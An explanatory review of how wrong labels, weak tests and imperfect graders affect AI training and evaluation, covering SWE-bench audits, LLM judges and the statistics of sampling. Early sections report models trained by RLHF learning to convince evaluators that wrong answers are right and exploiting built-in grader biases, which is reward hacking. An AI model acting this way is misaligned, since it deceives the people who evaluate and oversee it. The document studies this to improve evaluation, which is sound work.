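Wen and colleagues tested for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a chatbot with a reward model.) They trained language models to answer questions and write programs, using an imperfect reward of the kind developers use to imitate human approval. When human evaluators judged the results, the trained models had become better at persuading them that wrong answers were right.

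To test whether the reward was the cause, the researchers repeated the training with a perfect one, given only if a model's answer was correct or its program passed every test. Accuracy rose, but the evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question task, the training had rewarded only the final answer, so evaluators often found the explanation unconvincing and said they were unsure. Wen and colleagues conclude that the models had learned from the imperfect reward to exploit people's weaknesses.

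A developer can't check whether training worked by measuring approval from the same kind of labellers the model was trained on. Approval might rise because the answers are better or because the mistakes are harder to spot. Expert labellers should be harder to fool than lay people, but training a model on their approval is also more likely to teach it what fools experts.

Gupta and Joshi's survey covers only automated rewards, so its later tests use models as evaluators instead of people. In one test, researchers built eight biases into automated graders. The model being trained learned to exploit six of the biases, after 68 to 478 steps.

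Another study trained models on medical rubrics. With a weak automated grader, the share of newly credited criteria that the replies hadn't met grew from 39 to 65 per cent during training. Training with a strong grader showed no such trend, but other models that judged the replies without seeing the rubrics preferred the untrained model's replies on 78.4 per cent of prompts. The strong grader applied the rubrics properly, but the rubrics left out much of what makes a reply good. Better graders can't fix that kind of error, just as they couldn't fix HealthBench's faulty first-aid criterion.

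The kind of error in a rubric also matters. In another study, rubrics that rewarded the opposite of what they should have cut a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics did much less harm. A rubric writer who forgets a criterion therefore probably does less harm than one who gets a criterion backwards.

### Expert and crowd labels at the same cost

None of this shows how much better a chatbot becomes when experts replace crowd workers. The restaurant-review study compared the two, but it trained small models to mark topics and phrases. A search found no published experiment that trained reward models or chatbots on expert and non-expert comparisons at equal cost.

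Some of the evidence is indirect. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that existing reward models often judge replies better than non-expert raters, so only the best labels can still improve them. If so, more crowd comparisons would add little, however cheap they were. For rubrics, Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models scored 35.9 on HealthBench when the rubric writers had a reference answer and 32.0 when they didn't. Good source material evidently helps, but this result doesn't compare experts with lay writers.

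The data for a first test already exists in MultiPref, a public dataset of comparisons for 5,323 prompts. Each pair of replies has four labels, given by workers of different expertise. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained reward models on this data and, by taking into account how strongly the labellers agreed, improved their scores on a standard benchmark by 3 points. An easy next step would be to train one reward model on the more expert labels and another on the rest, which the paper did not do.

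A fair comparison would also have to account for price. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that judge answers about images and text, paid experts $250 an hour through Surge AI. At that rate, $50,000 buys 200 hours of expert work. The same money buys 2,000 hours of crowd work at $25 an hour, the top of the range for simple labelling tasks. The crowd could label many more pairs, or label each pair several times and take a vote.

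The missing experiment would give crowd workers and experts the same prompts and the same budget, train a reward model on each group's labels, and use the two reward models to train identical copies of a chatbot. Other experts, not told which chatbot wrote which answer, would then check the answers against sources. They should count how often each chatbot is wrong and, separately, how often its wrong answers convince a reader. A third copy, trained the same way but using only as many crowd labels as there are expert labels, would show whether any difference came from the quality of the labels or their number. The questions should include some that any careful reader can judge and some that need professional knowledge, because crowd labels might well produce the better chatbot for the first kind but a much worse one for the second.

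## Engineers and AI agents auditing the same programming tasks

A developer who wants to find wrong labels before training can pay more experts to look for them or use AI agents, which are models that can open files and run programs on their own. In 2026 OpenAI tried both on the same programming tasks and published the counts. The tasks came from a public test set, so the results apply to private training data only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close because, as Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, developers also train coding agents on tasks in this format.

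### Hidden tests as labels

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and report problems with it. Each task is based on a reported problem, called an issue, that a developer later fixed. The developer submitted the fix along with short test programs that check it. The benchmark gives an AI agent the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. The agent then writes its own change, or *patch*, without seeing the tests.

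A grading program runs two sets of tests on the patch. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set passes both before and after the original fix, and shows whether the patch has broken anything else. A patch counts as correct only if it passes both sets. The tests therefore serve as the label, like an answer key, except that they check how the code behaves instead of comparing it with a stored answer.

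The developers wrote these tests to confirm that one particular fix worked, not to grade other solutions, so a test may require a detail that isn't in the issue. In one task, a user asks that a diagram-drawing tool show the types of variables. The hidden tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that comes from the original fix and isn't in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails.

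Tests can also be too weak. One task is to write a *cache*, which stores results so that a program needn't compute them again. The tests check only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never saves or finds anything passes. In training, these tests would reward an agent for writing that useless cache, while the strict test would penalise good work.

Strict tests are harder to prove faulty than weak ones. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) explain in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that a wrong patch that passes is enough to expose a weak test. But when a patch fails, the patch or the test may be wrong, and someone has to read a loosely worded issue to decide which.

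### The 500 tasks that developers approved

OpenAI hired 93 software developers to weed out unfair tasks (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Each of 1,699 tasks went to three developers, who separately rated from 0 to 3 how unclear the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. The developers didn't necessarily know the projects beforehand, but they had passed a trial and had time to study the code.

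OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings for each task and discarded any task rated 2 or 3, so one developer's objection was enough to remove it. OpenAI accepted that this would remove some good tasks. In all, it discarded 68.3 per cent of the tasks and picked the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. The best score for GPT-4o, its main model at the time, rose from 16 per cent on the original benchmark to 33.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified.

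In the review, developers rated whether the tests would reject a valid solution, but not whether the tests would accept an invalid one. A developer who noticed a weak test could report it only in a box for other problems.

### Why 59.4 per cent is not the error rate of the set

By early 2026 the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had stalled at around 80 per cent, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused this. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests required details of one particular fix. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

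OpenAI had chosen the 138 tasks because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. This selection concentrated the faulty tasks, just as screening concentrated wrong answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4 per cent of the full set of 500, which is above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10 per cent.

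The true share is probably higher, because a model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced the setting.

Aggarwal and Hu used two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to check all 500 tasks for overly strict tests. Each model read the task's description and tests, and a task was flagged only if both models judged it unfair. This method flagged 117 tasks, or 23 per cent. On a separate group of tasks that earlier evidence had marked as clearly unfair or clearly fair, it flagged 89 per cent of the unfair tasks and 4 per cent of the fair ones. It may do worse on borderline tasks.

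The researchers then tested the flags by having Claude loosen the suspect requirements and regrading 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new fix. With the looser tests, 61 per cent passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they also had Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged, and 29 per cent of the failed patches passed. The difference is good evidence that many of the flags were right, though some of the newly passing patches may have been wrong in the part that the looser tests no longer checked.

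### Two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Its 731 public tasks come from 11 projects, and people added requirements to each issue so that agents would know what the tests expected. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* describes all the tasks as "human-verified". The best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026 after its own audit.

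OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts at them. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways.

Agents investigated each task with access to the project's code. They could run the tests, study the models' failures and check whether nearby code resolved an apparent ambiguity. After several independent runs, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision.

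Five experienced engineers also reviewed each task. They formed a view from the description, the tests and the original fix, and could then read the automated analysis before choosing their labels. They sent disagreements and doubtful cases for further review.

| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks called broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the 286 flagged tasks | 70% | 87% |
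| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Weak tests as the main fault, share of all tasks | 4.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30 per cent of the tasks were faulty. Some faults were obvious. In one task, the instructions showed a line of text that began with one space, but the hidden tests required two, so an agent that copied the example exactly would fail.

When the agent review named a kind of fault, the engineers' choices overlapped with it in 74 per cent of cases. But the engineers ticked several categories for one task more often than the agents did, which makes an overlap more likely.

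OpenAI gives only the totals, so it is harder to tell how often the engineers and agents agreed that a task was broken. The agents flagged 200 of the 286 tasks and the engineers flagged 249, so at least 163 tasks must have been flagged by both. If the engineers flagged all 200 of the agents' tasks and 49 others, the two reviews agreed on 237 tasks, or 83 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, would still be only about 0.51, because both reviews called most of the tasks broken.

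Much of the gap comes from weak tests, which were the main fault in about 69 tasks according to the engineers and about 30 according to the agent review. This may be because the agents had models' failed attempts to work from. Strict tests produce such failures, but weak tests let bad patches pass, so the agents have no failures to investigate. An engineer can still find a weak test by checking which parts of the request no test covers.

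### What the comparison can and can't show

OpenAI's figures don't directly compare agents with people, because a researcher decided every case in the agent review. OpenAI doesn't report how often that researcher overruled the agents. The engineers could also read the automated analysis before labeling, so their labels weren't fully independent.

OpenAI suggests that its agents flagged fewer tasks because they were cautious and missed faults that people saw. But the engineers may also have flagged some fair tasks. The agents could check the surrounding code, and some requirements that look arbitrary in a description are obvious to anyone who knows the project's conventions. Other engineers could test this by trying to solve the disputed tasks from the description alone.

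The largest unknown is how many of the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag are broken. OpenAI reports no human review of them. Both reviews covered only tasks that the filter flagged, so neither count includes broken tasks that it missed. If a tenth of the unflagged tasks were broken, the engineers' total would rise from 249 to about 294, or 40 per cent of the set. Reviewing even a small random sample of the unflagged tasks would have given some idea of the real number.

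A smaller audit shows that judging a model's flags takes expertise too. For *Every benchmark is broken*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the author had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the test coverage of every task in Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Claude gave 15 tasks a low rating, even though people had already spent an average of three hours reviewing each task in the set. The author checked all 15, decided that two ratings were mistakes, and didn't know enough about the subject to judge another three.

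### Audits of all 731 tasks

Three other groups have reviewed every public task in SWE-Bench Pro. Aggarwal and Hu gave the whole set to the same two models, again looking only for strict tests. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a model to score the tests for quality, checked the results manually, and kept only tasks that scored at least 80 out of 100. Dan and colleagues describe the most thorough review, which the benchmark's makers at Scale AI carried out with the company Reflection AI.

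| Audit | What counted against a task | Tasks out of 731 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Any serious fault, among flagged tasks | 200 (27%) |
| OpenAI, engineers | Any serious fault, among flagged tasks | 249 (34%) |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Strict tests | 258 (35%) |
| *SWEPatchTest* | Test quality below 80 out of 100 | 270 (37%) |
| Dan and colleagues | Any repair or removal | 480 (66%) |

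The 66 per cent is so high mainly because it includes faults in the grading software. In 247 of the 480 tasks, the main problem was the software or the computer set-up, and another 21 had no clear defect. In the remaining 212, or 29 per cent of the whole set, the instructions and the tests didn't match, the tests were too weak, or the instructions gave away the solution. That share is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two audits may not have found the same tasks.

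Aggarwal and Hu's figure is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's because it covers only one kind of fault but exceeds OpenAI's count for all kinds. Either OpenAI's filter missed many strict tests or the two models flag too many tasks. Aggarwal and Hu had no SWE-Bench Pro tasks known to be fair, so they couldn't measure how often the models flag fair tasks in that benchmark.

Dan and colleagues provide better evidence on how far to trust an agent's flag. Their agents, with some human help, also flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three engineers, each working in a programming language they use professionally, spent 404 hours judging every flag. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks, and 26 of the rejected flags were for instructions that supposedly gave away the solution. OpenAI's agents may look more cautious than these partly because a researcher had already removed their false alarms.

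The agents missed faults as well. Dan and colleagues repaired 119 tasks whose tests required something the instructions didn't state. Confirmed flags led to only 25 of these repairs. The other 94 came from a final review of the whole set. Many were small additions, such as the exact wording of a message, and a capable agent might have guessed some of them.

The agents did better when they could examine attempted solutions. One audit compared the instructions with the tests and the original fix, without running anything. Another ran strong agents on every task and had a model look for reasonable patches that the tests had rejected. This second audit found 39 suspect tasks that reading alone had missed. In one, a program had to list the applications on a Mac. The instructions led agents to report "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". No agent had solved this task, but after the engineers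 corrected the instructions, all five agents that tried it succeeded.

When engineers changed the instructions in response to a flag, a colleague who had seen neither the original task nor its solution had to write a patch from the new text. The change went ahead only if that patch passed the hidden tests. This is a much stronger check than asking the colleague whether the text looks clear, because a missing requirement makes the patch fail.

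Claude Opus 5 now solves 99.4 per cent of the remaining 642 tasks. Nearly all of them can therefore be solved, but the tests may still not be strict enough, because weak tests would also produce high scores. The engineers removed 33 tasks, mainly for inadequate tests, and did not write new ones. Scale AI has an interest in its benchmark's reputation, so it would be useful for outside engineers to look for bad patches that still pass.

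### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

A patch can pass a reasonable set of tests and still be one that no project would accept. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often this happens. It asked four *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers worked on three of the projects in the benchmark, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

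The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68 per cent of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure, so a model with 34 per cent approval would score 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

They gave three main reasons. Some patches didn't properly fix the problem, some broke other parts of the program, and others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. In the first two cases, the tests gave the patch the wrong label. In the third, the label was correct, but the tests checked only whether the patch worked, while the maintainer was also judging the quality of the code.

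A test checks only the cases its writer thought of. Maintainers can work out what the person who reported the problem wanted, think of cases the tests leave out, and remember which other features rely on the same code. They also know whether the next developer could understand the change. But people miss mistakes that running the code would reveal. METR's maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, though they knew the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

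The maintainers' verdicts are themselves uncertain. In the baseline, they approved only 68 per cent of the fixes that their own projects had already accepted, perhaps because standards had changed or because maintainers differ in taste. Only one maintainer reviewed each patch, so the study doesn't measure how often two would agree.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The maintainers found a valid patch for only one issue, which seems to conflict with the audits that found so many strict tests. The sample is small and METR didn't choose it at random, so the true rate could easily be several times higher. A maintainer might also reject a patch for poor style even though the test it failed was unfair.

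The result is weaker evidence about current agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and none of the models had the chance to revise its patch after a maintainer's comments, as a human developer normally would. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the style problems.

A developer who trained a model on these tests alone would give the same reward to two patches that pass, even if a maintainer would accept one and send back the other. A rubric for code quality could distinguish them, but several maintainers would have to write it, since one person's rubric might reject a third of the code that the project had approved.

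## How much human checking an automated audit still needs

In most automated audits, as in OpenAI's reviews of SWE-Bench Pro, nobody checks the labels that the auditor didn't flag. How much this matters depends on what the developer wants from the audit. A model can do much of the work of finding wrong labels. It can help estimate how many there are only if people also check a random sample, and it can't decide what the developer wants a label to mean when the rules don't settle it.

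### What the flags save

Suppose a developer has 10,000 labels, of which 800 (8 per cent) are wrong. The auditing model flags 80 per cent of the wrong labels (its *sensitivity*) and 10 per cent of the correct ones (its *false positive rate*).

| | Wrong labels | Correct labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 640 | 920 | 1,560 |
| Not flagged | 160 | 8,280 | 8,440 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

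If experts check every flagged label and correct the wrong ones, 160 errors remain, and the error rate falls from 8 to 1.6 per cent. The experts find one error for every 2.4 labels they check, compared with one for every 12.5 if they picked labels at random. If each check takes 15 minutes and an expert earns $111 an hour, the average that Mercor advertises, checking the flagged labels costs about $43,000, while checking all 10,000 would cost about $278,000.

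Accepting every flag without expert review would make the data worse. If the labels are simple verdicts such as "acceptable" or "not acceptable", reversing all 1,560 flagged labels corrects 640 errors but creates 920 new ones, raising the number of wrong labels from 800 to 1,080. Deleting the flagged labels is safer, since only 1.9 per cent of the remaining 8,440 are wrong, but it also removes 920 correct labels, perhaps including many of the hardest.

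False alarms also take up more of the experts' time as the labels get better. If only 100 of the 10,000 labels were wrong, the same auditor would flag 80 of those errors along with 990 correct labels, and the experts would have to check about 13 labels to find each error.

### Sampling the labels that nobody flagged

Checking the flags shows the developer that 640 labels were wrong, but it can't show how many errors the auditor missed. If 1,600 labels had been wrong and the auditor had caught only 40 per cent of them, the experts could still have found 640 errors among 1,560 flags, but 960 errors would remain instead of 160.

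To tell them apart, people have to check a random sample of the unflagged labels. In the original example, a sample of 300 would contain about six errors, for an estimated error rate of 2 per cent. The 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 1 to 4 per cent, or about 80 to 360 errors among all the unflagged labels, which is imprecise but rules out 960. Checking the sample takes 75 hours and adds about $8,300 to the cost of checking the flags.

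If the experts find no errors in the 300, the developer can be fairly confident that few remain. With a true error rate of 1 per cent, the chance of a clean sample would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049,

or just under 5 per cent. A clean sample of 300 therefore limits the error rate to about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the size of the sample, so showing that fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong takes a clean sample of about 3,000. Even a limit of 1 per cent allows 84 errors among the 8,440 unflagged labels.

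These figures assume that the experts make no mistakes. If they miss a third of the errors, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the upper bound on the error rate at 1.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. If they wrongly reject 2 per cent of correct labels, they will report about six errors in a sample of 300 that has none. A second expert should therefore check each reported error. The developer can also mix the 300 labels in with the flagged ones and have experts give their own answer before they see the stored label.

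### Errors that the auditor shares

An auditor is likely to miss mistakes that it would make itself, including those that an expert copied from a similar chatbot. The example so far has left this out by assuming that all wrong labels are equally easy to catch. Suppose that half of the 800 errors are ones the auditor would make itself, and that it flags only 20 per cent of them. It catches 80 of these 400 errors and, as before, 80 per cent of the other 400, which is 320, so 400 errors remain.

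| | Auditor shares none of the errors | Auditor shares half of them |
|---|---|---|
| Labels flagged | 1,560 | 1,320 |
| Flags that are real errors | 640 (41%) | 400 (30%) |
| Errors among unflagged labels | 160 (1.9%) | 400 (4.6%) |
| Errors expected in a random sample of 300 unflagged labels | 6 | 14 |

The random sample shows that more errors remain in the second case. A developer who looked only at the flags could easily conclude that the labels were better, because the experts confirm fewer errors.

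The remaining errors are also the more harmful kind. Of the 400, 320 match the auditor's own mistakes, so a similar model would probably make them in training too and earn rewards for them.

Developers can plant errors in the data and count how many an automated auditor flags, but this measures its sensitivity only to the kind of error they plant. If an engineer replaces correct answers with random ones, the auditor might flag nearly all of them and still miss most of the mistakes that it and the people who wrote the labels both make.

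### Three audits of public test sets

Few audits publish enough to fill in all four cells of the first table. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) provides enough because two people checked every label before any model did. The labels translate English sentences into first-order logic formulas. One sentence in the MALLS dataset says that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, but the stored formula meant the reverse, that every relaxing vacation includes both.

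The reviewers, a PhD student and a research fellow, found wrong formulas in 117 of 275 FOLIO entries (42.5 per cent) and 42 of 100 MALLS entries. GPT-4 had generated the MALLS formulas, but the dataset's makers said people had checked this portion. The FOLIO rate overstates the share of sentences that are wrong, because 73 of the entries are stories of about six sentences, and an error in one sentence makes the whole entry count as wrong. If each faulty entry has an error in only one sentence, about 18 per cent of the sentences are wrong.

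Brunello and colleagues then tested whether a model could have directed the reviewers to the errors. The model marked each formula "yes" for correct, "no" for incorrect or "?" for uncertain or ambiguous, and wrote a replacement unless the answer was "yes". A simulated reviewer checked the uncertain formulas first, then those marked "no", then those marked "yes", and corrected every error it reached. With Google's Gemma 4 31B, the reviewer had to check 20 per cent of the FOLIO labels before 90 per cent of the set was correct. For MALLS, the reviewer had to check 5 per cent. A reviewer working in random order without a model would have had to check 76 per cent of either set to reach the same level.

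Much of that saving came from the model's replacement labels. Going from 42 wrong labels in MALLS to 10 takes 32 corrections, and a reviewer who checks five labels can make at most five of them, so the model must have made at least 27. For FOLIO the figure is at least 35 out of 90. No human had approved most of these replacements at that point, so a developer who stopped there would be trusting the model to write labels as well as audit them.

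Good models accepted few wrong labels. Gemma marked about half of the formulas "yes", and more than 97 per cent of those were right. The average across the study's three models and three datasets was 93 per cent. However, one dataset contained no wrong formulas, so any label accepted there had to be right. Without that dataset, the average falls to about 90 per cent, meaning about one accepted label in ten was wrong.

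The last errors also take the most work to find. With Gemma's best set-up, a reviewer had to check 17 per cent of FOLIO to reach 90 per cent accuracy and 35 per cent to reach 95. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, reaching 90 per cent took checks on 46 per cent. Telling Gemma to be more sceptical made the ranking worse. The real reviewers were less reliable than the simulated one, since they initially disagreed about whether a formula was correct in 9 per cent of FOLIO entries and 7 per cent of MALLS entries. Brunello and colleagues advise testing the method on a small set of checked labels before using it on new data or with a new model.

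In the audit of IslamicTurathBench, a new test set on classical Islamic scholarship, people checked only the questions that automated checks had flagged. In *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues describe the test set, which has 3,465 questions based on 35 scholarly works. Before releasing it, they ran several models on the questions and flagged any question if its source passage didn't seem to match, if leading models all scored badly on it, or if two automated graders gave very different scores to an answer.

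These signs flagged 462 questions. Experts corrected 112 and left 350 unchanged, so only 24 per cent of the flags were right, compared with 41 per cent in the worked example. Accepting every flag would have changed about three good questions for each bad one. Most corrections made a question clearer or revised a reference answer, and 12 changed the answer key of a multiple-choice question.

The 112 corrections amount to 3.2 per cent of the test, which is a minimum. Specialists had reviewed the questions before the audit, but Gaben and colleagues report no later check of the 3,003 that the models didn't flag. If 3 per cent of those also need correcting, that would add about 90 corrections. Checking a random 300 of them would have taken about two-thirds as much work as the experts had already done on the flags.

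The three signs also covered some questions better than others. The experts corrected 7.5 per cent of the open questions that came without a source passage, but only 1.1 per cent of the multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice keys may be better, but only one of the three signs, low scores from the leading models, could flag a multiple-choice question. A program marked those answers by comparing letters, so there were no graders to disagree, and there was no source passage to mismatch.

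Looking for low scores from leading models could still miss some errors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions, which a researcher then selected and edited, and Gemini 3 Pro was one of the models whose low scores signaled a possible problem. If Gemini 2.5 Pro misread a passage and nobody noticed, Gemini 3 Pro might misread it in the same way, match the incorrect answer key and score well.

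Zhang (2026) is more open about this problem in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*. The original test, MMLongBench-Doc, has 1,082 questions about long PDF documents. Zhang looked at questions that one system had answered confidently but got wrong according to the answer key, and changed 106 labels. In one case, the key gave the change in an Amazon accounting allowance as 60.3 per cent, but the allowance had fallen from 156 to 62, so the right answer was −60.3 per cent.

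The 106 changes cover 9.8 per cent of the test, but Zhang warns that the overall error rate "remains unmeasured" because nobody has checked a random sample. A capable system also disagrees with the key on about 95 counting and listing questions, but Zhang couldn't prove those keys wrong. If all 95 are wrong, the share rises to 18.6 per cent, which still excludes any wrong key that the system matched. The changes may also favour the system that prompted them, because they remove errors that lowered its score but leave errors that lowered only its rivals' scores.

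| | FOLIO | IslamicTurathBench | MMLongBench-Doc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in the set | 275 | 3,465 | 1,082 |
| Labels wrong or corrected | 117 | 112 | 106 |
| Share of the set | 42.5% | 3.2% | 9.8% |
| How people chose what to check | They checked everything | Three automated signs | Mainly one system's apparent mistakes |

The third row doesn't provide a sound ranking of the three sets, because only the FOLIO figure is an error rate. The other two figures depend on both how many errors there were and how many the search found, and only a random sample could separate the two factors.

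### Correcting many model labels with a few human ones

Sometimes a developer only wants to know the error rate, for example to decide whether a batch of labels is worth buying. The auditor's flags alone give a poor estimate. In the worked example, the auditor flags 15.6 per cent of the labels, almost twice the true error rate of 8 per cent. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small sample of human-checked labels to correct such an estimate.

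Count a verdict of "wrong" as 1 and a verdict of "right" as 0. The corrected estimate is

share flagged in the whole set + average of (human verdict − auditor's verdict) in the sample.

Suppose experts check 500 labels drawn at random from all 10,000. On average, 40 of these are wrong. The auditor flagged 32 of the 40 and missed 8, and it also flagged 46 correct labels. Each missed error counts as +1 and each false alarm as −1, so the correction is (8 − 46) / 500, or −7.6 percentage points. The auditor flagged 15.6 per cent of labels, so the corrected estimate is 15.6 − 7.6 = 8 per cent, which matches the true error rate.

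The experts could have ignored the auditor and counted 40 errors in 500 labels, which also gives 8 per cent. The auditor is worth including only if it makes the estimate more precise. With these figures, the basic method makes the estimate less precise, because the auditor's false alarms vary from sample to sample and add more noise than its correct flags remove.

A later version of the method gives the auditor less weight. In this example, the best weight is about 0.39, so each flag counts as 0.39 of an error in both parts of the formula.

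| Method, with 500 human checks | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Human checks alone | 1.2 percentage points |
| Basic correction | 1.4 percentage points |
| Correction with the best weight | 1.0 percentage points |

Experts working without the auditor would need about 690 checks to match the last row, so the auditor saves 27 per cent of their work. In practice, the developer has to estimate the best weight from the same small sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) cites studies showing that this can add a lot of uncertainty when there are few human labels. The method also gives only an error rate, so after paying for 500 checks, the developer knows that about 800 labels are wrong but has found only 40 of them.

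### The limit on what a judge can save

The same method can measure how often a chatbot's answers are right, with a second model as the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

In the simplest setting, every answer is either right or wrong, the human labels are correct, and people label a random sample of the answers. The judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are right. If the judge checks the answer to a yes-or-no question by working out its own answer and comparing the two, its verdict is right exactly when its own answer is right. For such a judge, "no more accurate" therefore means no better at the task.

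Such a judge helps little even when its mistakes fall in useful places. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right. A judge that is also right 90 times might reject all ten wrong answers and ten right ones. This is about the most useful way to make ten mistakes, but half of the rejections are false alarms, and a human has to check rejected answers to find out how many. With the best weight on its verdicts, the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by 44 per cent. The saving approaches 50 per cent as the model's accuracy approaches 100 per cent.

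The limit also applies to the worked audit, because the auditor's verdicts are right 89.2 per cent of the time (640 correct flags and 8,280 correct approvals), while 92 per cent of the labels are right. The auditor therefore can't save more than half of the human checks needed to estimate the error rate, and it actually saved 27 per cent. In their own tests, Dorner and colleagues found savings "even more modest" than the theoretical limit.

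A judge that is clearly better than the model it evaluates can save more human checks, so the limit matters most for the newest models, which may have no better judge. The limit doesn't restrict how well a model can find errors. With the same auditor that saves only 27 per cent of the checks needed for an estimate, experts can still find 640 wrong labels in 1,560 checks.

### When a model judge costs less than people

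Choi and colleagues worked out when a model judge is worth using to measure accuracy. Eight models each judged the other seven's answers, making 56 pairs, on two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Pro, which is text only, and MMMU-Pro, which also includes images. The sets' answer keys stood in for human labels, so the study tests the audit of model answers, not of stored labels.

Their method uses people to measure the judge's errors and then corrects for them. If the judge accepts a share *s* of right answers and a share *a* of wrong ones, the model's accuracy is

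(share of all answers accepted − *a*) / (*s* − *a*).

On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. If it accepted 62 per cent of some model's answers, that model's accuracy would be (0.62 − 0.40) / (0.84 − 0.40), or 50 per cent. Because of the division by 0.44, an error of one point in the share accepted changes the accuracy by 2.3 points. This effect grows as the two acceptance rates get closer, so a judge that accepts right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate is almost useless, however often its verdicts are right.

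When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro, one of the strongest pairs, using the judge would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. Claude's verdicts were right 84 per cent of the time, but GPT-5.5 had answered about 81 per cent of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have done nearly as well. In the best pair, GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B and reduced the human labels needed by about 31 per cent.

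The judge saved human labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro. Whether those six would also save money depends on what a human label costs, because the judge has to read many answers and each reading has a price. The judge becomes cheaper when a human label costs more than

- $0.09 for the best pair
- $0.34, $0.75 and $0.80 for the next three
- $4.33 and $21.55 for the last two.

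An expert who earns $111 an hour and takes three minutes per answer costs $5.55 a label, so the judge would save money in five of the six pairs. If a crowd worker did the labeling at 50 cents a label, the judge would save money in only two.

These estimates understate how much human checking the judge needs, because Choi and colleagues leave out the work of finding wrong answers. People need those answers to measure how often the judge accepts wrong ones. If a model is right 92 per cent of the time, people have to check about 1,250 of its answers to find 100 wrong ones.

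In another way, the estimates are too harsh. Choi and colleagues use the human labels only to measure the judge's errors, although a random sample of human labels is also direct evidence about the model's accuracy. Their formula for the number of human labels needed without the judge, divided by the number needed with it, is

θ(1 − θ)(*s* − *a*)² / [θ√(*s*(1 − *s*)) + (1 − θ)√(*a*(1 − *a*))]²,

where θ is the share of answers that are right. For the auditor in the worked example, θ is 0.92, *s* is 0.90 and *a* is 0.20, which gives 0.38. By this method the auditor would make the developer buy 2.6 times as many human labels, whereas the weighted correction saves 27 per cent with the same auditor. The result of 6 in 56 is therefore a verdict on one way of using a judge, and a better method would probably help in more cases.

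Both approaches need human labels that represent the whole set. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), evaluations can become biased or unstable when a judge is better on some parts of a set than on others. If a developer measures the judge's errors on tax questions and uses them to correct results on contract law questions, the answer may be precise but wrong. Measuring the errors separately for each subject avoids this, but takes more human labels.

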